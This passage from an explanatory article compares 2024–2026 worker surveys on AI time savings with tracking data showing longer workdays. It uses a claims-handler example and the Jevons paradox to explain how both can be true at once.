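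In the Danish survey, in late 2024, 12% of users at workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training said that AI had created new workloads for them. About 5% of users were doing more of the same tasks, and 8% had taken on new ones. Where employers promoted AI, the share with new tasks was higher, at about 17%. So the Berkeley pattern existed in a much broader workforce, but most users there didn't report it. AI also created new work for 4% of non-users. Among teachers the figure was 10%, largely because they had to deal with students' use of AI.

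### Time saved in the surveys of 2026

Northeastern University's survey ran from 21 June to 11 August 2026, during ActivTrak's study period, and included 20,275 workers. Lazer and colleagues found that 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. That is nearly three quarters of the 45% who used AI at least monthly.

The 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, about a fifth of AI users, accounted for more than half of all the hours reported saved. Eight hours a week is 96 minutes a workday, while ActivTrak found that AI users' days were 90 minutes longer.

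Respondents came from a non-random online panel, though Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population. The larger problem for a comparison with ActivTrak is that they asked how much time AI saves, not how long people work. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few colleagues used it. This fits the Berkeley researchers' account of rising expectations, though ambitious employers may both promote AI and demand more.

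Two smaller polls came from companies with products to sell. EconoTimes reported that in the poll for Hubstaff, a time-tracking vendor, 39% said they used the time AI saved to finish work earlier, and 26% said they used it to do additional tasks. Hubstaff didn't weight the results. Its chief executive used them to argue that employers are failing to turn the saved time into capacity for more work, a problem Hubstaff's software might help with.

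Zoom, which sells meeting software with AI features, worked with the polling company Morning Consult to survey more than 1,000 knowledge workers. In *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, Royle (2026) reported that 43% of AI users said they saved an hour or more a day. Royle wrote that they were spending the time on breaks, but the article's 80% figure is for people who say they *would* use it for a real break, so it doesn't show that they leave their desks.

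None of these surveys estimates the gap that ActivTrak reported. People may overstate how much time they save, but even if their reports are accurate, they could still be working longer days.

### Saving time on each task and working longer

Suppose a claims handler named Tomas takes 30 minutes per claim and finishes 16 in an eight-hour day. With AI, each claim takes him 20 minutes. If he keeps handling 16, he can stop after 5 hours 20 minutes. If he handles 24, he still works eight hours. If his manager notices how fast he has become and gives him 27, he works nine hours.

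In that last case, if a survey asked him how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, he should answer 4.5 hours, because he saves 10 minutes on each of 27 claims. ActivTrak's software would record, also correctly, that his day was an hour longer. By the survey's definition, the extra claims increase the time he saves, which would have been only 2 hours 40 minutes with 16 claims. We therefore can't tell from a large reported saving whether someone's day got shorter.

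Jiang and colleagues compare this to the argument of the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons that more efficient engines would lead people to burn more coal, because each unit of work became cheaper. The same can happen with labour if there is enough demand for additional work. A software company may have years of features still to write, but a claims office with no backlog doesn't need Tomas to process 27 claims a day.

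AI can also save one person time while creating work for another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped developers produce more code, and pull requests per reviewer about doubled. A developer there could truthfully report saving hours each week while a colleague stayed late to review the code. In the Hubstaff poll, 45% of AI users said they spent at least an hour a week reviewing or correcting colleagues' AI output.
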